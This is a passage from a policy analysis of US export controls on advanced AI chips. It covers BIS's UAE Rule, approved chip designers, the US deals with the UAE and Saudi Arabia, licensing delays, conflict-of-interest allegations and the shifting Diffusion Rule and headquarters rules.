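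BIS did not discuss cloud customers in the UAE Rule. It pointed to the general definition of an end user in the export regulations, which leaves some doubt about how the rule treats a listed company that rents its chips to an unlisted one over the internet. The rules on renting to Chinese companies are clearer. Approval does not lift the separate requirements that depend on the user or the use, which since November have included the Remote Access Rule. Even Amazon would need a license if its UAE data centers gave Chinese companies more computing power than that rule's limit, unless the computing was used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

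G42 and its cloud and AI business, Core42, are on the list provisionally. BIS explained in the preamble that they will have to apply to keep their status if they do not become "U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. BIS did not define the term, which could mean registering a company in Delaware, moving the headquarters to the United States or selling a majority of the shares to Americans. For the eight American companies, BIS used the more precise phrase "U.S.-headquartered," so it may have meant something different by "U.S. companies," or the drafting may have been loose.

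The deadline is also unclear. Under a note to the list, both companies' approval "shall automatically expire" on April 6 unless BIS gives notice. The note makes no exception for companies that have become American, though read with the preamble, it probably means that BIS would issue a notice for such companies. But a lender deciding in December 2026 whether to finance a G42 data center would have about four months of certainty, much less time than it takes to build one.

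MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list. BIS wrote only that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX for chips and servers. This gave MGX a larger advantage in July than it does now. Under the Remote Access Rule, applications for the UAE generally carry a presumption of approval, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). MGX is therefore now in much the same position as any other Emirati applicant without a Chinese parent.

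To join the list, companies not among the eight, including American ones such as Anthropic, must request an advisory opinion, BIS's formal answer to a question about its rules. The Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretary of State and the national security adviser and decide within 30 days, and can approve the company for chips, Strategic Trade Authorization or both. BIS must tell the company within five days of the decision and, if the company is approved, starts the process of adding it to the list.

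BIS expected the rule to save very little paperwork. It estimated that exporters would file about 50 fewer license applications a year for all kinds of goods, saving 25 hours and $950. But those savings come only from filling in fewer forms, and one application can cover thousands of chips. Listed companies benefit by avoiding the wait for a decision and the risk of denial.

### Trusted chip designers

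BIS also uses lists of approved companies before a chip leaves the factory. Companies such as Nvidia design chips and pay a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Until 2025, a foundry had to rely largely on what the designer told it about a chip's performance. BIS had warned foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. It then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits.

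A customer could also get around the warning by ordering a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and having a packaging company, which turns bare chips into finished products, build it into something more powerful. Some contracts also barred foundries from examining their customers' design files. BIS wrote that evasion was "not hypothetical" and that Chinese companies had persistently used intermediaries and shell companies.

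In January 2025, BIS began requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process (roughly 16 nanometers or smaller) was a controlled data-center chip. They could overcome the presumption if BIS trusted the designer, if the foundry verified the chip itself, or if an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished product had fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.

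BIS named 33 approved designers. Most are American, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Boeing, but seven are based in Germany, Taiwan, Japan, Finland or the Netherlands. BIS also approved 24 packaging companies, including KESM Industries of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil, although it later judged that chips sent to either country had a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. A country-group rule could hardly have distinguished these companies from the countries they are based in.

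The same committee that runs the VEU program vets these companies. It considers their compliance record, their ownership, their history of buying advanced chips, and whether they can prevent diversion. BIS can require a visit before it approves an applicant. Companies based in, or owned from, Macau or a D:5 country cannot apply, because BIS thinks they could face pressure to give foundries false information. A company that is refused faces no new license requirement and can apply again.

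Because vetting takes time, designers from Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries can use "authorized" status until BIS decides whether to trust them individually. They qualify only if they have no parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer has to give the foundry information about itself and its chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry also completes a form covering warning signs, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a customer that seems to be overpaying.

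As these rules are worded, the UAE's move to A:5 also means that a chip designer based in Abu Dhabi can now qualify for authorized status, which designers based in Israel cannot get.

After April 13, 2026, designers would have had to apply for full approval, and would have kept their temporary authorized status for only 180 days after applying. A week before that deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to December 31 to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process the applications. BIS estimated that the extension would bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers, so it apparently did not expect most of the requests to succeed, at least not soon. A designer that applies on the last day will have until the end of June 2027 to win approval.

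The Remote Access Rule made approval more important. BIS required licenses for controlled chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorized. It also barred designers from using the two routes based on checking the chip, including the transistor count, if they are located in, or have a parent based in, a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five newly restricted countries.

Suppose a start-up in Singapore designs a camera chip with 10 billion transistors. In October 2026, TSMC could confirm the count and ship the chip without a license. Now the start-up generally has to get onto the approved list, because Singapore is in neither A:1 nor A:5 and its own companies cannot be authorized. 이 (2026) reports in South Korea's Electronic Times (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*) that small and medium-sized designers without approved status were the main users of the closed routes.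 The article also describes the scheme BIS wanted to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a company in Southeast Asia, split an AI chip into pieces that each fall under the transistor limit, and have the pieces made in South Korea or Taiwan.

That is a weakness in a test based on counting transistors, and vetting the designer is a reasonable response. But the start-up with the camera chip must now satisfy a committee in Washington before selling a product that BIS does not want to control. South Korean companies may also lose business, since six of the 24 approved packagers, including Samsung, are Korean and their confirmation no longer helps these customers.

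### Unequal treatment, thin criteria and lobbying

Critics of named approvals can first point out that they favor American companies. In the UAE, the American companies' approvals have no expiry date and cover other sensitive goods as well as chips, while the two local companies' approvals cover only chips and last nine months. In Malaysia and the other newly restricted countries, local companies must apply for approval, while American ones are exempt. A government hoping to develop its own AI industry might conclude that the United States is mainly approving its own exports.

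Supporters of giving American companies better access have a fair point about enforcement. BIS can fine an American company, and prosecutors can charge its executives, far more easily than they can reach an Emirati company with few assets in the United States. But BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, which would cut a company like G42 off from the American chips its business depends on. The difference in enforcement justifies some difference in treatment, perhaps more frequent inspections or reports for foreign companies. It does not explain why an American company that no one has vetted should have better access in Malaysia than a local company that is willing to be vetted.

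The criteria also lack detail, though this varies a lot between lists. For chip designers, BIS published the factors its committee weighs. For the UAE, it wrote that it would judge requests for Strategic Trade Authorization case by case on national security and foreign policy interests, "including the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record." It gave no criteria for requests to receive chips. An Emirati cloud company knows it will get an answer in about five weeks but has little idea how to get approved.

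BIS could reply that a published checklist would help a front company prepare a convincing application. That concern has some merit, but the VEU rules and the designer rules both include published factors, and BIS evidently thought that was safe. Unlisted Emirati companies can still apply for an ordinary license, with its presumption of approval, so a vague procedure harms them less than it would if the list were their only way to get the chips.

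The UAE Rule also sets out far fewer duties than the older programs did. The data center VEU program included inspections, limits on customers and restrictions on moving the chips. BIS set no comparable conditions for license-free chips in the UAE Rule, and it left the address column blank for G42 and Core42, so their approval is not tied to particular buildings. Other agreements, including the 2025 framework between the two governments, may contain such conditions, but sellers and rivals cannot tell from the rule. This gap is serious because the case for trusting operators depends heavily on what they have to do in return.

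Lists also give companies a strong reason to lobby, because a cloud company on the UAE list can build without waiting for licenses while its unlisted rivals wait. BIS gave no reasons in the rule for including Apple, for example, or for leaving out other American AI companies. Fewer officials are also involved than in the VEU program. The Secretary of Commerce decides on the UAE list and has to consult only the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The VEU committee includes officials from the Defense and Energy departments, who have less reason to care about sales.

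Companies also lobby for individual licenses, which BIS normally keeps confidential. The UAE list is public, so anyone can ask why a company is on it. Naming MGX in the preamble let outsiders see a favor that officials could otherwise have done quietly. To reassure people that the companies were chosen on security grounds, the government would also need to publish its reasons.

### Changing owners, and the dispute over G42

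A company can also change after BIS approves it, by taking new investors, selling a division or forming a joint venture. The programs for validated end users and chip designers require applicants to give information about their ownership. The UAE list automatically covers every subsidiary of the eight American companies, but BIS did not define "subsidiary" in the rule. If Oracle and an unlisted Emirati fund each owned half of a new data center company, it would be unclear whether that company was approved.

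An expiry date is a simple remedy, because it forces officials to review the approval. BIS set one only for G42 and Core42. It could have given the American companies longer terms, perhaps five years, without disturbing their plans much.

Critics already have concerns about G42. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42 because of its ties to Chinese companies. Two and a half years later, the department put it on a list of trusted recipients. People who share Gallagher's view think a company with this history should have to apply for each shipment, so that officials can block further shipments if they learn something new.

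Defenders of the approval can say that G42 cut its Chinese ties as Washington asked, and that rewarding it gives other companies a reason to do the same. BIS also stations an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to watch for illegal procurement. The approval expires in April 2027, so G42 still has an incentive to comply.

Whether G42's separation from China lasts depends partly on the Emirati government. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, has chaired both G42 and MGX. This may make G42 more reliable, since the government has a great deal to lose if its relationship with the United States suffers. But it weakens the claim that BIS can trust a company without trusting its country. If the UAE's leaders decided they needed closer technical ties with China, G42 would be unlikely to refuse.

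The American companies on the list have a related problem. Microsoft can vet its staff and customers in Abu Dhabi, but it cannot stop the government there from taking control of the building. BIS had argued in the Diffusion Rule that the location of the largest clusters mattered even when nobody diverted a chip, and approving a good operator does not answer that argument. Approval works best against smuggling and careless customer checks, because the operator controls those risks.

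## The case for deals and case-by-case licenses

Supporters of deals think the United States should get promises from foreign governments before it allows chip exports. Microsoft can promise to guard its servers in Abu Dhabi, for example, but only the Emirati government can promise not to interfere with them. Supporters also want the United States to ask for investment and distance from China. Officials can bargain for these terms only if they can refuse an export, so a published rule that grants exports automatically would remove their leverage.

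Partners also differ in what they can offer. The UAE is a rich oil producer whose largest trading partner is China, so Washington might ask it to invest in American data centers and drop Chinese suppliers. It might ask another government for more military spending or lighter regulation of American technology companies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy gave examples like these in a May 2025 Carnegie Endowment article, though they preferred that Washington bargain within a system of tiers.

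Trump officials have made the case more enthusiastically. *'Do we have to alienate everybody?'* (Combs, 2025) takes its title from a question that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, asked at a round-table discussion. Sacks saw no reason to offend the countries on one side of the Persian Gulf when Iran, on the other, was already hostile to the United States. In Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, he said China would have loved to make the Gulf deals but Trump made them first.

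Nazak Nikakhtar, who ran BIS for part of Trump's first term, praised the bureau for dropping countrywide limits and attaching confidential conditions to each license, an approach she considered stricter. She was speaking to Bloomberg, whose story Transport Topics published as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

Officials can bargain like this only where sellers already need a license. A seller can ship H100s to a German company without one, so officials have no approval to withhold. Sales to the Gulf did need a license, because the 2023 requirement stayed in force when the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, as the law firm O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025) explains. Trump's Gulf deals therefore depended on a country-group control that Biden's officials had written.

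Bargaining can also weaken export controls. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies that listed firms partly own. China responded by limiting exports of rare earth magnets, and BIS suspended the rule after Trump's trade talks with Xi Jinping. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, say this made export rules a "diplomatic bargaining chip" and departed from past practice. Once Washington has shown it will trade away a security rule, other governments have a reason to push for more concessions.

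### The Gulf deals, from promise to delivery

Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, presented the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The UAE committed to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones. The plan centers on a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and operate with American partners. The two governments promised to tighten checks on customers and to reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and approved providers, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

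Under a draft agreement that unnamed sources described to Reuters (Malay Mail, 2025), the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and perhaps until 2030. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest. For each facility G42 built at home, it would have to build a similar one in the United States. The sources warned that the terms could change, and said a working group would later decide which chips counted as advanced and what security to require. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story published by KSL, noted that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department mentioned giving the UAE more chips.

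The reported allowance fits the published plan. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, so the campus would use about five years of the allowance. Unlike the Diffusion Rule's limits on computing power, the allowance counts chips, so it would permit more computing power with each new chip generation.

BIS issued the first licenses in late 2025, for billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The licenses covered data centers that American companies run in the UAE and left out G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. On November 19 the government authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each (Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

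By Harithas's conversion, 35,000 GB300s equal about 135,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country license fewer than that over three years, even with government assurances, though a single validated company could have had twice that number by the end of 2026. The 35,000 chips are only about a third of G42's share of the reported allowance for one year. By Soliman's estimate, they would use about 70 of the 5,000 megawatts planned.

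| | UAE | Saudi Arabia (Humain) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public promise | May 15, 2025 | May 13, 2025 |
| License | Late 2025 for American companies; November 19 for G42 | November 19, 2025 |
| First delivery announced | May 8, 2026 | December 29, 2025 |
| Promise to delivery | Almost 12 months | About 7½ months |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised the Saudi company Humain 18,000 chips at a forum in Riyadh (Fortune, 2025). Humain's chief executive later announced that a first shipment had arrived (Saudi Gazette, *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips*, 2025). That was about six weeks after the license, so most of Humain's wait came before approval.

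The UAE waited another five and a half months after G42's license for its first shipment of chips. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the shipment, but The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) does not give the number of chips or name the recipient. BIS may have had little to do with this second delay. G42 was still building the campus, and Iran had been attacking the UAE with drones and missiles since the war with the United States and Israel began in February.

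Even so, a year is a long time in this industry. Soliman, who supports what he calls "compute diplomacy," wants Washington to specify how long delivery will take after approval, because a chip is most valuable before the next generation arrives.

### What the United States got in return

The headline figure is the UAE's pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. How much of this resulted from the chip deal is hard to tell, because the UAE made the pledge in March 2025, two months before the AI agreement, though it may have done so partly in the hope of getting chips. The pledge averages $140 billion a year, while the White House put the UAE's total direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. Even allowing for other kinds of investment and purchases, this gap is a good reason to judge the deal by the money that arrives rather than the amount pledged.

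The security promises are more specific. Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that American officials could use to confirm that no one was accessing G42's clusters improperly. A German cloud company needs no license, so it does not have to offer anything like this. If the system works as Helberg described, it is probably the best evidence that case-by-case bargaining can win commitments that the United States would not get by placing a country in a favorable group.

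The Gulf states' distance from China is harder to judge. Al Otaiba said the UAE was "not hedging" and was all in on American technology. But Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that an Emirati government platform runs on Tencent's cloud and that Huawei's cloud business is helping the Saudi government build a data platform. It suggests that Washington require Gulf governments to replace such services as a condition of the deals.

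G42 itself has sold off Chinese investments, but Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* cites reporting that the company moved its China holdings to a new investment firm, which would mean they stayed under Abu Dhabi ownership. Soliman told Reuters in 2025 that the deal let the UAE work more closely with the United States on chips and cloud computing while keeping its trade with China, which seems a fair description of what Washington has gained so far.

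### The draft rule of March 2026

In early 2026 the administration considered turning the Gulf approach into a general rule. On February 26 the White House office that reviews regulations listed a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on its website as under review. On March 5 the Commerce Department posted on X that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach they had taken with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. On March 13 the department withdrew the draft without publishing its text.

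Everything else came from leaks. Sellers would have needed permission for virtually all AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). In *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, Reuters described two thresholds in a document it had seen. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their governments. For 200,000 or more, officials were considering asking the foreign country to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. It isn't clear what they intended for orders in between.

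The draft would have given Washington bargaining power over allies that it now lacks. A German or Japanese company planning a very large cluster currently needs no license, but under the draft its government might have had to offer investment first. Bargaining would also have been more predictable, because every government would have known roughly what it had to offer for 200,000 chips. Officials who like to negotiate may see that as a drawback, since it is hard to demand more than the published terms from a buyer who would have agreed to it.

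A US official told Reuters that the rule "was always a draft" and that the discussions reported in the press were preliminary. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to lead in AI while protecting national security. The administration still made deals individually, and in July BIS wrote a rule for the UAE alone.

### Whether BIS can handle the work

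Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy assumed dozens of negotiations when they warned about staff time, and the administration has made only a few deals. But BIS's headcount has also fallen by 101 people, or 19%, since 2024, according to the Bloomberg story. At least 15 licensing officers have left, along with the director responsible for chip licenses, and the office that worked with allies on export controls is empty.

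BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, calculated in a July 2026 letter that this was 20% below the average for 2019 to 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also complained that the average wait had grown from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025.

The comparison leaves out 2024, when the average was already 60 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Nearly all of the increase therefore came while Joe Biden was president. BIS also notes that the 62-day average is well within the 90 days its regulations allow and came in a year when the government shut down for 43 days. The staffing problem predates this administration as well. Congress's auditors found that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016 (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication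 About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025)).

Chip companies describe much longer waits. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% of the exporters surveyed in early 2026 reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 33% reported more than 300. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and trade associations distributed the survey, so companies with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Most respondents also sell to China, where BIS has more reason to hesitate. The seven that did not list China as a primary market still reported a median of 135 days.

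Both sets of numbers could be accurate. BIS averages the time it took to process completed applications, so an application pending for a year does not affect the average until it is decided. Simple applications for other goods also bring the average down.

Some of the delay may come from officials' discretion over individual licenses. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, often demands the final word. Kessler's predecessors rarely got involved in individual applications. When companies complained about delays, Kessler reportedly told them to call him.

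A person familiar with BIS's operations denied the account of Lutnick's role and told Bloomberg that tighter control had not caused a backlog. The person attributed the drop in processed licenses partly to the shutdown and partly to a 15% fall in applications. The White House said officials were taking a "hands-on approach" and the days of rubber-stamping were over. BIS planned to add 100 staff by July 2026, and its budget rose by 23%, although most of the new money is for enforcement.

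It makes sense for a senior official to give personal attention to 35,000 chips going to G42, but BIS handles more than a hundred applications a day, and the Remote Access Rule has since added buyers in five more countries. The Carnegie warning applies to BIS more now than it did in 2025.

### Conditions that outsiders cannot read

The Commerce Department approved the chips for G42 and Humain on the condition that both companies meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements," but it did not publish those requirements. Nikakhtar may be right that they are stricter than the Diffusion Rule, but nobody outside the government and the companies can check. The Diffusion Rule at least set out its security standard, customer restrictions and inspections in the Federal Register.

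Soliman supports the deals but wants their requirements published. Chipmakers and data center operators could then invest with more certainty, and other governments could copy the arrangement. He hopes countries in East Africa and South Asia will make similar agreements, which is difficult when they cannot see what the UAE and Saudi Arabia agreed to.

Defenders have two good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of how G42 guards its clusters would help someone trying to break into them, and a government that has made an unusual concession may not want its neighbors or China to know. Sacks also argues that compliance is easy to check whatever the exact terms, because AI servers are large machines that inspectors can count.

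These reasons apply to only some of the conditions. BIS could publish how often a company must report, who inspects its sites and what happens if it breaks the terms, without describing any locks or cameras. It could also publish the general test a company has to pass. Without a published test, a company in Kazakhstan or Qatar willing to do everything G42 did cannot know whether that would be enough.

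### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

When officials decide by private negotiation, outsiders can reasonably ask what else the parties discussed. Most of the suspicion about the UAE deal concerns World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in 2024 with Steve Witkoff, now Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons.

Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for about half a billion dollars, according to Senate Banking Democrats, who rely largely on Wall Street Journal reporting. Tahnoon is the Emirati security adviser and has chaired G42 and MGX. The Democrats say that at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs, and that two senior G42 figures joined World Liberty's board. They also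 say that in May 2025, the month of the AI agreement, World Liberty announced that MGX would use its digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

The Senate Democrats list ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE, including the November license for G42, and raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. In February, House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate whether conflicts of interest had influenced the chip deal.

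The White House has denied that Trump has any conflict of interest, and World Liberty has denied that the investment had anything to do with chips. The public evidence shows money and favorable decisions close together in time, but no agreement to exchange one for the other. Some of the record has an innocent explanation. Humain received the same allowance as G42 on the same day, the first UAE licenses went to American companies, and the administration had wanted to loosen Biden's controls on friendly countries generally. But Biden's officials, citing worries about China, had refused Tahnoon chips on this scale.

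These allegations would be easier to settle if BIS had published a test, because officials or critics could then show whether G42 had passed it. Without one, the defenders' argument depends on trusting the officials whose motives are in question. Published rules also attract lobbying, as the UAE list did, but they give outsiders more to examine.

### What courts and Congress can do

The 2018 export control law lets BIS skip the comment period for new rules. It also exempts BIS from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that usually lets a company harmed by a federal agency's decision ask a court to overturn it as arbitrary.

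For individual licenses, the exemption from court review matters more than the exemption from public comment, because an agency would not seek comment on a single license. An applicant that has waited a year for a decision can complain to Congress or call Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, but it generally cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to make BIS decide. Constitutional claims remain possible, though a licensing delay rarely supports one.

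Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires BIS to decide license applications expeditiously, with a suggested goal of 30 days, and to keep applicants informed of their status and explain denials. Yet several companies told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out where their applications stood, an expense small companies are less able to afford.

Congress also has limited information. A law passed in August 2025 requires BIS to report every year on license applications involving companies on its Entity List and its list of military end users (Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025)). G42 and Humain are on neither list, so the requirement doesn't cover their licenses. A House bill would require quarterly figures on applications, approvals, denials, and waiting times by country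 and type of good, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 8289*. Those figures would reveal delays, but the bill would not limit officials' discretion over licenses.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block licenses to sell advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with large arms sales. Warren introduced it with Jim Banks, a Republican, to keep the chips from helping China's military, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Because the bill concerns adversaries, it would do little about deals with the Gulf.

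Defenders of discretion reply that the system already has checks. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State can all review a license, and a dispute between them can in theory go to the president. Defenders can also argue that foreign governments will offer less if Congress may undo the bargain afterward. Experience with arms sales suggests this worry is exaggerated. In May 2025 the State Department approved a $1.4 billion arms sale to the UAE over the objections of key members of Congress.

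## How predictable each method has been

Since 2023, country groups have been more predictable than named approvals or single licenses for close allies, but for few others. The main reason to expect them to be more predictable is that anyone can look up a country's group in a public table.

| Method | Policy | In effect from | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country group | License requirement for D:1, D:4 and D:5 | November 17, 2023 | BIS moved the UAE to A:5 on July 10, 2026 but kept a requirement for it, and added five named countries on November 19, 2026 |
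| Country group | Diffusion Rule, published January 15, 2025 | Compliance due May 15, 2025 | BIS set it aside on May 13, 2025 and rescinded it on November 19, 2026 |
| Headquarters | License requirement for Chinese-owned buyers anywhere | November 17, 2023 | BIS confirmed it on May 31, 2026 and announced a broad reading of it in November 2026 |
| Named approval | License-free supplies for Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China | 2023 | BIS announced the end on August 29, 2025, with 120 days' notice |
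| Single license | Nvidia H20 sales to China without a license | November 17, 2023 | Officials required a license in April 2025 and promised to grant licenses in July |
| Single license | Presumption of denial for chips like Nvidia's H200 going to China | November 17, 2023 | President Trump announced a change on December 8, 2025; case-by-case review began on January 15, 2026 |

### Eighteen months under a rule that BIS did not enforce

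BIS gave companies four months to prepare for the Diffusion Rule. Two days before they had to comply, it announced that it would not enforce the rule, would issue a regulation formally rescinding it, and would replace it later (BIS, *News and Updates*). A draft replacement reached the White House for review in February 2026, but BIS withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The formal rescission took until November.

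In the meantime, the regulations required a license to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, but BIS was enforcing much less than that. As it explained in the Federal Register in July 2026, it still required licenses for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (except countries also in A:5 or A:6) and for companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose owners were based there. A Malaysian buyer therefore needed no license in practice, but the seller had to rely on a press release that contradicted the regulations.

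In its press release on the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department "announced" a rescission on the web page but "initiated" one in the PDF. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted the difference in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce told GAO that it had only begun rescinding the rule. GAO agreed and concluded that the rule remained legally in effect. It also concluded that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before the decision took effect.

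Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* told companies that GAO's finding did not change what they had to do. That was sound practical advice, but sellers' only protection was an instruction to BIS's enforcement staff, which BIS could have withdrawn. BIS also punishes old violations. In June 2026 it fined the German company Bosch for shipments to Huawei that began in 2020. A penalty for relying on BIS's announcement would have been hard to defend, and BIS gave no sign of wanting one, but a cautious lender might still have preferred the rule removed.

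These changes had little effect on buyers in closely allied countries. A German-owned company in Germany could buy H100s without a license before the Diffusion Rule and while BIS was not enforcing it, and it still can. If BIS had enforced the rule, the company would have had to sign a statement about where the chips would go, but it would not have needed a license.

### How the headquarters rule got lost

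The announcement caused more trouble for sellers with Chinese-owned customers outside China. Since November 2023, they had needed a license to supply such customers in any country. When BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule, it merged this requirement into the new worldwide one for the most powerful chips, because the worldwide requirement covered every buyer. It kept the existing requirement for less powerful data-center chips.

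BIS then stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. Read literally, its announcement let a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore buy H100s without a license but still required one for weaker chips. BIS can't have intended this, but a seller could cite some of the announcement's wording to justify such a sale.

BIS took more than a year to settle the question. It explained in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, that the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the pause was narrower than some companies may have assumed. Seventeen days after issuing the guidance, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the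 guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

Baker McKenzie noted that the guidance left two questions open. Lawyers had been asking since 2023 whether a company could have more than one "ultimate parent." BIS used the plural in one sentence without explaining it, so it was unclear whether a data center owned equally by a Chinese company and a Singaporean one needed a license. BIS also let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using the chips they already had "until further notice," but did not say who qualified.

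### A 2023 rule with a meaning announced in 2026

BIS went further in November 2026, in the preamble to the Remote Access Rule. Many companies had taken the headquarters rule, which covers chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, to mean that a Chinese company could not buy the chips but could rent time on someone else's. BIS wrote that the rule "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where the Chinese company receives or uses the chips directly. In BIS's view, a shipment to another company's data center was also "for" a Chinese company that bought the chips, even indirectly, or remotely used more than half of the data center's computing power.

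BIS described this as an explanation of the existing rule, so it applies to sales going back to November 2023. The National Law Review (2026) called the position retroactive and suggested that it was new.

Several pieces of evidence support the critics. BIS advised in 2009 that its rules did not cover computing capacity and reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict cloud rentals, Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports. That vote suggests that most members thought existing law allowed the rentals. In May 2025, BIS warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training certain dangerous AI models for Chinese customers "even where no export violation occurs," in the words of Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's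 *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The warning makes most sense if BIS thought some of this work was legal.

BIS has a reasonable reply to each. The old opinions addressed whether renting out computing power is itself an export, whereas the headquarters rule applies to the earlier sale of the chips. A bill covering all rentals would still have been useful if the existing rule reached only the largest customers. The May 2025 warning is consistent with BIS's position, because a Chinese customer using less than half of a data center would not have triggered the older rule. BIS had also written the headquarters rule partly out of concern about Chinese companies using cloud servers abroad.

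BIS's reading is possible, and a court might accept it. Critics can more easily show that the reading was unpredictable than that it is wrong, because they need only show that a careful company would not have known about it. BIS's May 2026 guidance covered only the headquarters rule and did not mention the 50% test. Morrison Foerster described BIS's claims about past data centers as "significant but contestable."

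BIS advised companies that had violated the rule to report themselves, which it usually treats as a reason to reduce a penalty. Two settlements from 2026 roughly show the difference. Bosch reported its own violations and agreed to a penalty of about $36 million on shipments worth $72 million. The chip equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, on shipments worth $126 million. At those ratios, a seller that had shipped $100 million of servers to a data center used mainly by a Chinese company might pay $50 million if it came forward and $200 million if BIS caught it.

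Two cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and both involved sales to companies on the Entity List, where the requirement was much clearer. If a seller thinks BIS has misread its own rule, coming forward would risk a penalty it might not owe. Its lawyers could reasonably advise it either to come forward or to stay silent.

### What happened to Samsung's and SK Hynix's approvals

The best test of named approvals so far comes from memory chip plants rather than AI data centers. In 2023 BIS expanded its validated end user program so that a few foreign chipmakers, including South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, could bring most American equipment, software and technology into their plants in China without separate licenses.

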